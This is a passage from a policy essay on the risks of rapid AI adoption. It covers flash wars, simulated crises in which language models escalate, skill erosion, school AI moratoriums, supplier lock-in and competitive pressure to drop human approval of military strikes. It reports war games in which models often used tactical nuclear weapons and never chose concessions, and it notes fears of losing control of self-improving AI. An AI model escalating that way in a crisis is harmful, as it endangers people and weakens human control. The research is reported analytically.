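Military planners worry about a "flash war", in which automated forces on opposing sides respond to each other so fast that a minor clash escalates before commanders can stop it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists this among the main fears about AI and deterrence. For example, each side might set its drones to move closer when the other side's drones approach, and to fire when an enemy radar locks on to them. The people who chose these settings could see both as purely defensive. No such war has happened, so the evidence comes from analogy, simulation and a few older near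 misses.

#### The flash crash

The usual analogy is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. An investment firm had started a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on trading volume and regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. American share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

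These were automated programs, mostly far simpler than current AI, and each did roughly what its owners had designed it to do. Regulators have since added more circuit breakers that stop trading when a price moves too quickly, but CNAS (2018), an American defence think tank, points out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. One side cannot easily create one alone. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that keeping people in the loop may only delay escalation unless something can halt it on all sides.

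The comparison is imperfect. Trades take a fraction of a second, whereas ships and ground forces take hours to move, so commanders have time that traders did not. They have less time with missiles, air defences and cyberattacks. Military mistakes can be harder to reverse, though, since the exchanges cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades after the crash, but commanders cannot undo a missile strike.

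In one Cold War case, a person did stop the chain. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the system did not use machine learning. An AI version would have to learn largely from simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones, and a future officer might trust it more than Petrov trusted his.

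#### War games

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND war game in which both sides had autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems, which the other side could misread. This was one exploratory game with imagined equipment, so it shows how such an escalation might start but not how likely it is.

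More recent experiments have had language models make the decisions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders. On each turn, each side chose an action without seeing the other's choice. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time.

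One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is directly relevant to fears about fast-moving wars, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase.

Several features of the game pushed towards escalation. It rewarded winning territory, and in some scenarios the leader was told that the opportunity might never come again. Random accidents sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent did not know it was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks came about this way. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

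Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one counts games and the other counts single decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include at least one nuclear attack. The rest of the gap could come from the different models and scenarios, the accidents, or the way each side reacted to the other. Only the last is the danger Perrow's theory would predict, and neither study isolates it. Researchers could do so by running the same crisis twice, once against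 an opponent that responds and once against a fixed script, and comparing how far the model escalates.

Both studies also found that small changes in the situation can affect the models' choices. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy between the two countries. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) kept the history of a simulated conflict the same and varied only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, a difference that is harder to justify.

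None of these experiments reliably compares language models with people. Jensen and colleagues had no human players. An older American study found language models more aggressive than security experts, but it used outdated models. The experiments are good evidence that a commander should not rely on one answer from a language model in a crisis, but weak evidence about how real forces would behave, since a headquarters would probably give the model different instructions and have officers discuss its advice.

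Governments also have strong reasons to be careful. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that leaders dislike limiting their own options and that armed forces want weapons that work. It predicts that a country will take dangerous risks with automation mainly if it fears that a first strike could destroy its ability to hit back. This offers some reassurance about countries with well-hidden submarines, but much less about those without them. It also offers little reassurance about conventional drones, where mistakes seem less serious and commanders may accept much more automation.

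### Why aviation became safer

The most serious objection to Perrow is that some complex, tightly coupled systems have become remarkably safe. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations train constantly and treat small errors as warnings. They also partly overcome the conflict Perrow saw between central control and improvisation. An aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor who sees something dangerous on the deck can stop a landing.

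Airlines have automated more and more of flying since the 1970s, while fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply. Better engines, weather forecasts and training account for some of the improvement, but the record shows that more automation does not always lead to more disasters.

Aviation has still had accidents much like those Perrow described. In 2002 two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in Germany. Their automatic warning systems issued coordinated instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who did not know this, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed him, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Airlines had not foreseen this interaction, and aviation authorities then made it clear worldwide that pilots must follow the automatic warning if it conflicts with the controller.

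Schools, hospitals and armed forces meet only some of the conditions that made this learning possible:

| What helps airlines | Hospitals | Schools | Armed forces at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of similar operations to learn from | Yes for common scans and prescriptions, less so for rare emergencies | Yes for routine marking, though learning is harder to measure | No, since large wars are rare and differ from each other |
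| Outside investigators who publish their findings | Sometimes | Yes after the PowerSchool breach, rarely for teaching software | Rarely, because of secrecy |
| Approval of important changes before use | For regulated medical devices, but not for much other software | Rarely | Usually, though a Pentagon board can now waive many requirements |
| Few people trying to cause a failure | Mostly, apart from criminals | Mostly, apart from criminals | No |

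Of the three sectors, hospitals come closest to being prepared for a bad update. They already keep the records that would reveal one, and many have procedures for working without computers, which they used during the CrowdStrike outage. But they often lack a way to pool what they learn. If a program starts missing tumours in 100 hospitals, each might see one or two extra misses and put them down to chance, while the combined figures would show the problem clearly.

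Armed forces can be highly reliable in peacetime, as aircraft carriers show. War removes some of the conditions that make this possible, including the kind of cooperation that the collision-avoidance system depends on. Both aircraft carry compatible equipment, and both crews want to avoid a collision. Opposing armies might also want to avoid an accidental war, but each has reason to hide how its systems will respond, because an enemy could exploit that knowledge.

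## Whether adoption can be reversed

The fifth premise of the case against rapid adoption is that many institutions will become unable to work without the systems they adopt, so discovering that a system does harm will be of limited use to them. If they can instead stop using a system easily, weak oversight, lost skill and linked failures do damage only until somebody notices and acts.

### Collingridge's dilemma

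In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge explained why a widely adopted technology is hard to change. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time smog and congestion became serious problems, people had already built suburbs whose residents depended on cars.

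Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He advised decision-makers to favour options where mistakes would show up quickly and cost little to correct. For example, a school might rent tutoring software by the year and keep its textbooks.

The dilemma is a matter of degree, because people have sometimes quickly dropped a technology that was in use everywhere. Rich countries stopped making most of the gases that damage the ozone layer by 1996, nine years after they signed the treaty to phase them out. They could do so because chemical companies had developed substitutes. For many uses of AI, the substitute is a person who can do the work unaided, so how easily an institution can go back depends partly on how much skill its staff have kept.

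### How a whole profession could become dependent

People who depend on AI could lose skill and so come to depend on it more. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) explores this with a mathematical model of many people who do the same task, some with AI and some without. Each person's skill is a number between 0 and 1, which is also the value of their unaided work. Work done with AI has the same value, *b*, whoever does it.

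Skill grows with practice and erodes with reliance on AI. In the main example, both rates are 0.2 per unit of time, so an expert who starts using AI keeps about 37% of the original skill after five units.

People also copy colleagues who do better. About once per unit of time, each person compares results with a random colleague. If only one of them uses AI, the person switches to the colleague's way of working with a probability of ½ + 0.4 × (the colleague's result − the person's own result). An expert who gets a result of 1 without AI and sees a colleague get 1.2 with it has a 58% chance of switching. If the colleague gets only 0.6, the chance is 34%.

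Suppose everyone starts as an expert. Someone who tries AI gets *b* while colleagues get 1, so AI spreads only if *b* is above 1.

If everyone has relied on AI for so long that they have lost their skill, a person who gives it up starts near zero and relearns gradually, reaching a skill of about 0.33 after two units of time and 0.63 after five. Nearly all their colleagues are still using AI and, at first, doing better, so most people who quit soon switch back.

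Quitting spreads only if quitters' skill, averaged over the time before they switch back, is higher than *b*. If people copied each other regardless of results, quitters would switch back at a rate of ½ per unit of time, and this average would be 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. The threshold in the example is slightly higher, at 0.32, because the least skilled quitters tend to switch back first.

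When *b* is between 0.32 and 1, experts therefore keep working unaided and dependent people keep using AI, even though both groups have the same tool. When *b* is 0.6, the dependent people would all be better off with their skill back, but none of them gains by being the first to try to regain it.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, presents a similar model. In it, work done with AI loses value as more people produce similar work, which gives them a reason to stop using AI. For example, a student who writes with a chatbot may stand out if few others do, but if a hundred do, they may all hand in much the same essay. Dependence becomes hard to reverse only if the effect of lost skill outweighs this loss of originality. Chatbots with more varied output could therefore make adoption harder to reverse,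 because users would have less reason to stop.

The table gives the thresholds in both models, on a scale where an expert's unaided work is worth 1.

| Model and setting | Experts adopt AI when its benefit rises above | Dependent people return when it falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Lambiotte, main example | 1 | 0.32 |
| Lambiotte, people relearn twice as fast | 1 | 0.49 |
| Lambiotte, people choose at random in 2% of decisions | 0.82 | 0.48 |
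| Frigerio and colleagues, main example | 0.925 | 0.325 |

The speed of relearning matters more for reversing adoption than the speed of forgetting. In Lambiotte's main example, faster forgetting doesn't change either threshold, but it makes a group easier to tip into dependence. With a benefit of 0.6, the share of AI users beyond which a group slides into full dependence falls from 71% to 48% if people forget four times as fast. This suggests that retraining courses would do more to keep adoption reversible than measures that slow the loss of skill.

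A temporary advantage can also have a permanent effect. Lambiotte simulated 10,000 people with a benefit of 0.6, at which few used AI, then raised the benefit to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might, and returned it to 0.6. When the increase lasted 15 units of time, the group always went back to working mostly unaided. When it lasted 17, most people were still using AI at the end of every run. If people reconsider their way of working about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months, which is shorter than the period for which many software companies offer introductory prices.

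A ministry that monitored only averages might miss the risk of adoption becoming irreversible. In one set of simulations, all groups started with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6, but some returned to unaided work while others became wholly dependent on AI. Skill among people who still worked unaided affected the outcome about three times as much as skill among AI users, whose skill was already eroding. A hospital that wanted to be able to return to unaided work would therefore need to know how good its remaining unaided doctors were.

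#### The assumptions behind these results

Neither group of researchers fitted its model to data about real workers. Lambiotte says the exact thresholds change under other rules for how people copy each other, although the general pattern remains.

Both main examples let skill fall to zero, a far larger decline than anyone has measured in experienced professionals. The Polish endoscopists found adenomas about a fifth less often after exposure to AI, and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear decline. The model by Frigerio and colleagues allows for a minimum level of skill. If skill never fell below 79% of an expert's, as in the Polish data, and originality did not matter, people could become stuck only if the tool's benefit was between 0.79 and 1. With the loss of originality in the model's main example, people could not become stuck. But originality hardly matters in a colonoscopy, since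 finding a polyp is just as valuable when the same software has found one elsewhere.

The people in these models also don't plan ahead. They copy what works for a colleague today, and no manager can tell everyone to stop using AI at once. A real hospital could do that and accept a period of worse results. With the rates in Lambiotte's main example and a benefit of 0.6, staff who had lost all their skill would overtake their AI-assisted results after about 4.6 units of time and make up the earlier shortfall after about 11. If a unit is a week, that would take under three months. But if the skill took two years to adapt instead of five weeks, making up the shortfall would take about four and a half years, and patients would receive worse care for nearly two of them, so few managers would choose to go back even though they could.

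Assuming that AI helps everyone equally also makes lock-in seem more likely. If experts gain more from AI than novices do, users have a reason to keep practising their skills.

### When the next generation learns less

The slowest losses to reverse may be those that affect how experts pass knowledge to novices. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) presents a model of economic growth in which people spend one period of life as novices and the next as experts. Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they cannot fully put it into words, so novices learn it only by working beside them. Experts take on novices because somebody has to do the routine work.

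If machines take over some of this work, output rises at once. But each project needs fewer novices, so the best experts take on fewer of them. The displaced novices train under weaker experts, learn less, and later have less to teach. Growth can therefore slow even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, so a government that counted only junior vacancies would miss the change.

In principle, a novice could pay a leading expert for training, because it will raise the novice's later earnings. Ide assumes that novices have no savings, cannot borrow against those earnings, and cannot work for a wage below zero. They can therefore offer only their labour, which automation makes less valuable.

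Whether automation reduces the number of juniors trained depends on how much time it saves the experts. Suppose a leading architect runs two projects with six juniors on each, and software cuts this to four on each. If she still runs two projects, she trains eight people instead of twelve. If the software saves her enough time to run four projects, she trains sixteen, and her knowledge spreads faster than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first case better, but nobody has yet tracked where displaced juniors go.

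The model fits law firms and software companies better than hospitals. Many health services decide how many trainees each department takes, so they could keep training places open even when the department no longer needed the labour. They would have to pay for those places, though, possibly out of the savings that had justified the software.

A related model shows how a manager could miss such a loss. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, assume that people put in less effort when AI helps them more, and that effort builds skill. More AI then raises output at each level of skill but moves people towards lower levels. For example, suppose that skilled staff produce 10 units of work a day and unskilled staff 5, and that AI raises these figures to 11 and 7. If the share of skilled staff falls from 80% to 40% over several years, average output falls from 9 to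 8.6, even though AI helps everyone who uses it. A trial of a few weeks would record only the increases. The numbers are illustrative, and with a smaller loss of skill the average would rise.

### What waiting is worth

An institution that cannot tell whether a tool will turn out well must either adopt it now or wait for evidence. Suppose a hospital is planning for the next ten years. It thinks a tool has an 80% chance of being good, in which case it will bring 10 units of benefit a year, and a 20% chance of being bad, in which case it will do 15 units of harm a year. Another hospital already uses the tool and will know within a year whether it is good or bad.

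| Choice | Total if the tool is good | Total if the tool is bad | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and, if the tool is bad, drop it after one year | +100 | −15 | 77 |
| Adopt now with no way to drop it | +100 | −150 | 50 |
| Wait a year for the other hospital's results | +90 | 0 | 72 |

The hospital should adopt the tool now only if it can drop it later. Otherwise it should wait, even though the tool and the odds are the same. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value." Here, the ability to drop the tool is worth 27, the difference between 77 and 50.

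Most real cases are somewhere in between. If leaving takes two years, adopting now is worth 74 and is still better than waiting, but if it takes three, adopting now is worth 71 and is no longer better. If the hospital can leave after one year but has to pay for retraining and new software, adopting now is better as long as those costs are below 25, or two and a half years of the tool's benefits.

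A hospital that can drop the tool after a year should adopt it now if the hospital is more than 60% sure that the tool is good. If it could never drop the tool, it would need to be about 94% sure.

Each year of waiting reduces the average by 8, so if the results take four years, waiting is worth only 48, which is less than adopting with no way to reverse the decision. The hospital also learns nothing by waiting if every other hospital is waiting too. Some hospitals have to adopt first, and a health service can arrange this by introducing a tool in a few hospitals chosen at random.

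Harm that appears late can weaken the case for waiting. Suppose that nobody can tell a bad tool from a good one for five years. Waiting that long is worth 40, while adopting now and leaving after five years if the tool proves bad is worth 65. The hospital does better to adopt now and make sure that it can still leave then. Waiting is better if the possible harm is large enough. If a bad tool did 60 a year in harm instead of 15, waiting would still be worth 40, but adopting and then leaving would be worth only 20.

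The calculation treats every loss as one that money can make up for, and it lets benefits to some patients offset harm to others. It also assumes that the hospital can stop using AI, but an institution may believe this and later find that it can't. Cases in which institutions have tried to stop are therefore useful evidence.

### Schools that changed course

New York City's schools have reversed their policy on AI twice. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the city blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, a few weeks after Los Angeles did, and that Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed. New York dropped its ban in May. By October it was setting up a policy laboratory to guide about 15 other districts, according to *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023).

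The lifting of school bans on ChatGPT shows that a school system can easily reverse a ban. It provides little evidence about whether a school system can give up AI, because ChatGPT was only weeks old when the bans began and no school had come to rely on it.

The restrictions of September 2026 are a better test, because by then pupils and teachers had had more than three years to get used to the tools. In March, New York had proposed much looser rules that left most decisions about pupils' use to individual teachers. Parents objected so strongly that the city withdrew the draft and paused software purchases over the summer. On 2 September it announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils, and the same day it emerged that Los Angeles had quietly imposed its own.

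| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils covered | Nearly 600,000, from classes for two-year-olds to 8th grade (about age 14) | All grades, between 378,000 and half a million pupils by different counts |
| What it stops | Software in which pupils use generative AI | Generative AI on devices that the district owns |
| Exceptions for pupils | Disabled pupils, pupils learning English, career courses, and pilots for up to 50,000 high-school pupils | No general exception for older pupils |
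| Teachers | May use AI to plan lessons and for administration | May use AI on district devices |
| Who decided | The mayor and the schools chancellor | Senior administrators, without a vote of the school board |

The details for New York come from *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026), and most of those for Los Angeles come from *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (Los Angeles Times). Members of the Los Angeles school board learned of the moratorium at a committee meeting. One member, Kelly Gonez, had thought the previous year's policy still applied.

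New York's pilots are small. A high school can run them in at most five classes, and pupils in the mathematics pilot use the software for no more than 20 minutes a week. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* tells families that teachers may not use AI for marking, for monitoring behaviour or for decisions such as whether a pupil moves up a grade. ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI* reports that more than 38 programs the city had allowed will lose their AI features if they do not meet its new standards.

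So far, both cities have found it fairly easy to take AI away from pupils at school, because teachers still know how to run a lesson without it and most pupils did little with it in class. But neither city has tried to take away the AI tools teachers use for lesson planning and paperwork, which account for most of the reported time savings. The moratoriums also don't stop pupils from using chatbots on their own devices at home. They are good evidence that a district can withdraw a tool, but only weak evidence of what would happen if it withdrew one its staff depended on.

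The moratoriums may also put poorer children at a disadvantage. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education non-profit Digital Promise, calls New York's decision a "knee-jerk reaction" in Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026). He expects children from better-off families to learn to use AI at home while poorer children go without. RAND's finding that teenagers in richer families already use AI more for homework gives this some support. The objection is strongest if early practice with AI is valuable, but nobody has shown that it is for young children.

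Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay says in The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* that the one-year pause is "not nearly enough time" to evaluate the technology. He would rather make companies prove that their products help pupils learn.

How much the city learns depends more on how it compares schools than on how long it waits. A coalition of parents, teachers, pupils and experts is due to make recommendations in April 2027, before the school year ends. The moratorium applies to every younger pupil, so the city can't compare them with similar pupils of its own who kept using AI. High schools have to apply for the pilots, so those that take part may be more enthusiastic or better run than the rest. If more schools applied than the city could take, it could choose by lottery and compare the schools it picked with those it turned away.

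Restrictions can also become hard to reverse. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if either city tries to loosen its rules, as both did in 2023. A pause that lasted longer than needed would also be a form of lock-in, and it would harm pupils whom a good tutoring program might have helped.

#### South Korea's AI textbooks

In March 2025 South Korea introduced AI textbooks for mathematics, English and computer science that adjusted exercises to each pupil. The government had planned to make them compulsory but let schools choose in the first year, and about a third adopted them. In August 2025, after a change of government, parliament downgraded them from official textbooks to optional extra material. Within months, the number of schools using them fell by about half.

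Schools could go back easily because they still had printed textbooks and teachers who knew how to use them. Publishers, who had invested because they expected a compulsory market, bore much of the loss and went to court. The reversal came after a single school term, too soon for pupils or teachers to have lost much skill. It fits Collingridge's account of an early correction, although moving quickly meant the government spent money on a large programme that it barely used.

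The Los Angeles school district has also lost an AI system without lasting disruption. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) notes that the district launched Ed, a custom-built platform for pupils, in March 2024, and that it later failed. Few people can have come to depend on it before it failed.

### When the supplier decides

An institution that wants to stop using AI may be unable to remove it from products it still needs. Keith Krueger, who leads an association of school technology officials, told Klein in 2023 that AI was "probably in almost every product that you already purchase".

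Google is the dominant supplier of classroom technology in the United States and says that 150 million students and teachers worldwide use its Classroom platform. In August 2026 it turned on its Gemini chatbot for many school pupils. After protests, it announced on 3 November that Gemini and Google Search would both be off by default in schools until an administrator turned them on, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Will Cut Off Search Access For Students* (2026). The change takes effect in early 2027. Administrators can turn on Search without Gemini, but Google says it cannot remove the AI summaries built into Search, so a school that rejects all AI will lose Search too.

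Google presented this as giving schools more choice. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, accused Google of using a search monopoly to force AI on schools. Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey report in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* that hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off the AI features and keep Search.

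Parents in Los Angeles complained at a committee meeting on Friday 13 November that pupils could still see the summaries, and by Monday the school district had blocked them. It used a filter from another company, which it has not named, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD blocks Google AI, despite tech giant's move to pressure schools* (2026). Fairfax County in Virginia has developed a plug-in that does the same.

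A filter can technically separate the summaries from Google Search, but it works only until Google changes the page. Board member Nick Melvoin told the Los Angeles Times that nobody knew whether the fix would last "a day, a week or indefinitely".

The district's chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, said that the district could change its default search engine "literally overnight". That is probably true, because pupils can search the same way on another engine. Replacing Google's other products would be much harder. Schools use its cheap Chromebook laptops, and teachers use its software to set homework, store documents and write to parents. To switch, a district would have to move years of files and retrain thousands of staff. This gives Google bargaining power even over a district that can easily replace its search engine.

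Six German states, including Berlin and Hamburg, have a four-year contract that lets schools choose an online storage and document service based on open-source software, according to It's FOSS's *Schools That Say No to Google's AI Will Be Saying Goodbye*. The states required open-source software, whose code anyone may use and adapt, partly so that they would be free to change suppliers. A school that fell out with the company running the service could in principle hire another to run the same software, though moving would take some work. The contract is too new to show whether schools will like the service enough to use it.

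#### Military suppliers

The problem is more serious for armed forces, because a supplier's terms can limit what they do in a war. A company that provides an AI model as a service can change the model, restrict its use or withdraw it, whereas a manufacturer that sells an army a tank cannot later restrict where the army drives it.

In February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. The grace period suggests that officials did not think the Pentagon could switch immediately, but it was a political deadline and does not show how long the work would take.

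A language model is probably one of the easier parts of an AI system to replace, because several companies sell models that can summarise a report or answer a question in plain English. Staff would still have to learn the new model's typical mistakes and repeat any tests they had done on the old one. The Maven Smart System, which US forces use for targeting, would be much harder to replace, because a rival company would have to rebuild the system's connections to all its data sources while the forces kept operating.

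Defense Secretary Hegseth's order to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their release could make changing suppliers easier, since units would regularly practice replacing one model with another. But a headquarters that replaces its language model every few months might still be unable to work without AI, because nobody left there could prepare a target list by hand.

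## Competition, and the argument for a gradual loss of human control

The sixth premise of the case against rapid adoption is that competition keeps single institutions from holding back, even when they see the danger. For example, a military headquarters that could still plan strikes by hand might stop doing so because it expects its enemy to be faster. If so, good evidence of lost skill or weak oversight may change institutions' behavior very little, because any institution that acted on it alone would fall behind.

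### Two armies

Suppose two hostile armies must each decide whether a person or a program approves every strike. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each army, and higher is better.

| | Army B keeps human approval | Army B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Army A keeps human approval | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Army A delegates | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

An army that delegates decisions to AI gains an advantage if its enemy does not, because it strikes faster. If both delegate, neither is faster, and both have less control over how the war develops.

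Delegating raises army A's result from 3 to 4 if army B keeps human approval, and from 1 to 2 if army B also delegates. Army A therefore delegates regardless of what it expects army B to do, and army B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 2, although both would have had 3 if they had kept human approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when both commanders are careful and well informed.

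The result changes if the weapons are unreliable. Suppose hasty delegation leads an army's weapons to hit its own troops or waste missiles on decoys, which lowers its payoff by 1.5. An army that delegates alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by keeping human approval. If its enemy has delegated, it gets 0.5 by delegating too, less than the 1 it would get by keeping human approval. Both armies therefore keep human approval. With these numbers, competition favours delegation only if unreliability lowers an army's payoff by less than 1.

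An army may not know how unreliable its weapons are until it fights with them. If both armies think the loss from unreliability is 0.5 when it is really 1.5, both will delegate and end up with a payoff of 0.5 each, which is worse than any result in the table.

Accidents can also harm the enemy, for instance by starting a battle that neither side wanted. Suppose that each army's unreliable weapons do 0.75 of harm to that army and another 0.75 to the enemy. The total harm is still 1.5, but each army ignores the enemy's share when it decides, so both delegate and again end up with 0.5.

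An army's beliefs about its enemy can matter as much as the weapons. Suppose that unreliability lowers an army's payoff by 1.5, as before, but that an army with human approval gets 0 instead of 1 against an enemy without it, because it is too slow to compete. Each army should then keep human approval if it is more than 50% sure that the other will, and delegate otherwise. Two armies could both delegate only because each expected the other to, even though they would both have preferred that both keep human approval. A commentary by CNAS (2019) argues that this is the real danger of talk about an "AI arms race", because the perception of a race could prompt every country to rush unsafe systems into use.

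Armies that face each other for years have more reason for restraint. In the original game, an army that secretly delegates gains 1 point a year until its enemy finds out and delegates too, and loses 1 point a year after that. Over ten years, cheating leaves it better off only if the secret lasts more than five. It might well last that long, because a satellite can photograph a missile launcher but not the software that approves its targets. An army that expects war next year may also care little about later losses.

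The game treats delegation as a single decision, but *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a spectrum of increasing autonomy that begins with tools for combining data and finding patterns. An army could move along this spectrum in small steps, each bringing a small advantage, without its commanders deciding to give up human approval.

### How strong the military pressure is

The former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argues in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that military superiority is not the same as security. Superior weapons may deter attacks, but they do not prevent accidents. Other countries also tend to copy new technology quickly and may spend less on safety, so the country that first developed a weapon could suffer when another fails to control it. Drawing on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, Danzig expects the American national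 security establishment to lose control of its own creations a number of times. He thinks that keeping people in the loop has "little and declining benefit".

Danzig also says that nobody can reliably estimate these risks. His argument is therefore a reason to expect some harm from hasty delegation, but it cannot show whether the harm is large enough to make restraint worthwhile. He also does not want the United States to abstain. In a more recent interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he discusses how the Pentagon's rigid structure leads it to give AI too little weight. In 2018 he recommended that the United States help its opponents control their own systems, which makes sense if their accidents can harm Americans.

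The sixth premise does not depend on an arms race in the strict sense. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there is one, but warns that military competition could speed up warfare, weaken human control and lead countries to test systems less thoroughly. Since then American policy has moved closer to a race. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that the risk of moving too slowly outweighed the risk of imperfect systems, and the April targeting doctrine cited adversaries' progress as a possible reason for full autonomy. Competition also affects suppliers. Anthropic, for example, lost a Pentagon contract when it kept its limits on military use.

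This is good evidence that competition speeds up adoption, but much weaker evidence that it will make armies give up human approval, which the Pentagon says it has not done. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) reports that Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. This speculation does not show what Chinese commanders plan to do, but American planners may still treat it as a warning.

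Enemies can also make delegation less attractive. ARI expects them to corrupt the data that a system learns from, jam its signals or learn how to provoke it into mistakes. The more an army relied on such a system, the more an enemy would gain by attacking it. If commanders took this risk seriously, they might keep requiring human approval out of self-interest. ARI fears that by the time they recognized the risk, they would already have committed to equipment that made human control hard to restore.

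Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint would last, because armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid. They think officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of their AI to avoid falling behind a rival. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The comparison is about AI that designs its own successors, not about targeting software, and the prediction about officials is a guess. But a leader who feared defeat could plausibly accept a risk that would seem absurd in peacetime.

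### Hospitals against insurers

American hospitals send claims to insurers, which check them and refuse some. Software can help hospitals write claims that succeed and help insurers find reasons to refuse claims. Suppose a hospital and an insurer dispute $10 million of claims a year. If both use staff, each ends up with $5 million and spends $1 million on the work, which leaves $4 million. A side that switches to a program spends $1.5 million instead, but wins an extra $1 million if its opponent still uses staff.

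| | Left for the hospital | Left for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Both use staff | $4 million | $4 million |
| Only the hospital automates | $4.5 million | $3 million |
| Only the insurer automates | $3 million | $4.5 million |
| Both automate | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

Each side does better by automating, whatever the other does, but both lose money when they both do it. If the program cost only $0.5 million, however, each side would have $4.5 million left after both automated, more than it had with staff. Whether this contest wastes money therefore depends on what the program costs compared with the staff it replaces.

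The table leaves out the patients, who may have to pay if the insurer refuses a claim and may face higher premiums if the hospital inflates one. Neither organisation has much reason to consider these losses. A patient who thought a refusal was wrong might also struggle to find anyone at either one who had read the claim.

An insurer can have a doctor formally approve decisions and still save nearly all of the doctor's time. In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had already flagged the requests because the treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses. Cigna said the program was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and helped to pay doctors faster. Insurers could use generative AI to handle requests that once needed careful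 reading in the same way.

The case shows how an insurer can save money by automating, but not that hospitals forced it to. Insurers' complaints that note-taking software inflates bills better fit the idea of a contest between insurers and hospitals, though some of the higher bills may be justified. Researchers could test whether each side is reacting to the other by checking whether insurers automate sooner in regions where hospitals already have.

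Competition may also penalise institutions that keep human staff, even when the staff do equally good work. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies prefer to deal with fully automated companies because those companies are faster. An automated insurer might settle a claim filed by a hospital's software in a day but take a month over one that needed telephone calls, and a hospital short of cash could not wait that long.

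Competition is easier to regulate among hospitals and insurers than between hostile armies, because hospitals and insurers are subject to the same courts and legislature. A law could give every patient the right to a proper review, and no insurer would lose business by complying because the law would apply to all of them. No authority can reliably impose a comparable rule on two countries at war.

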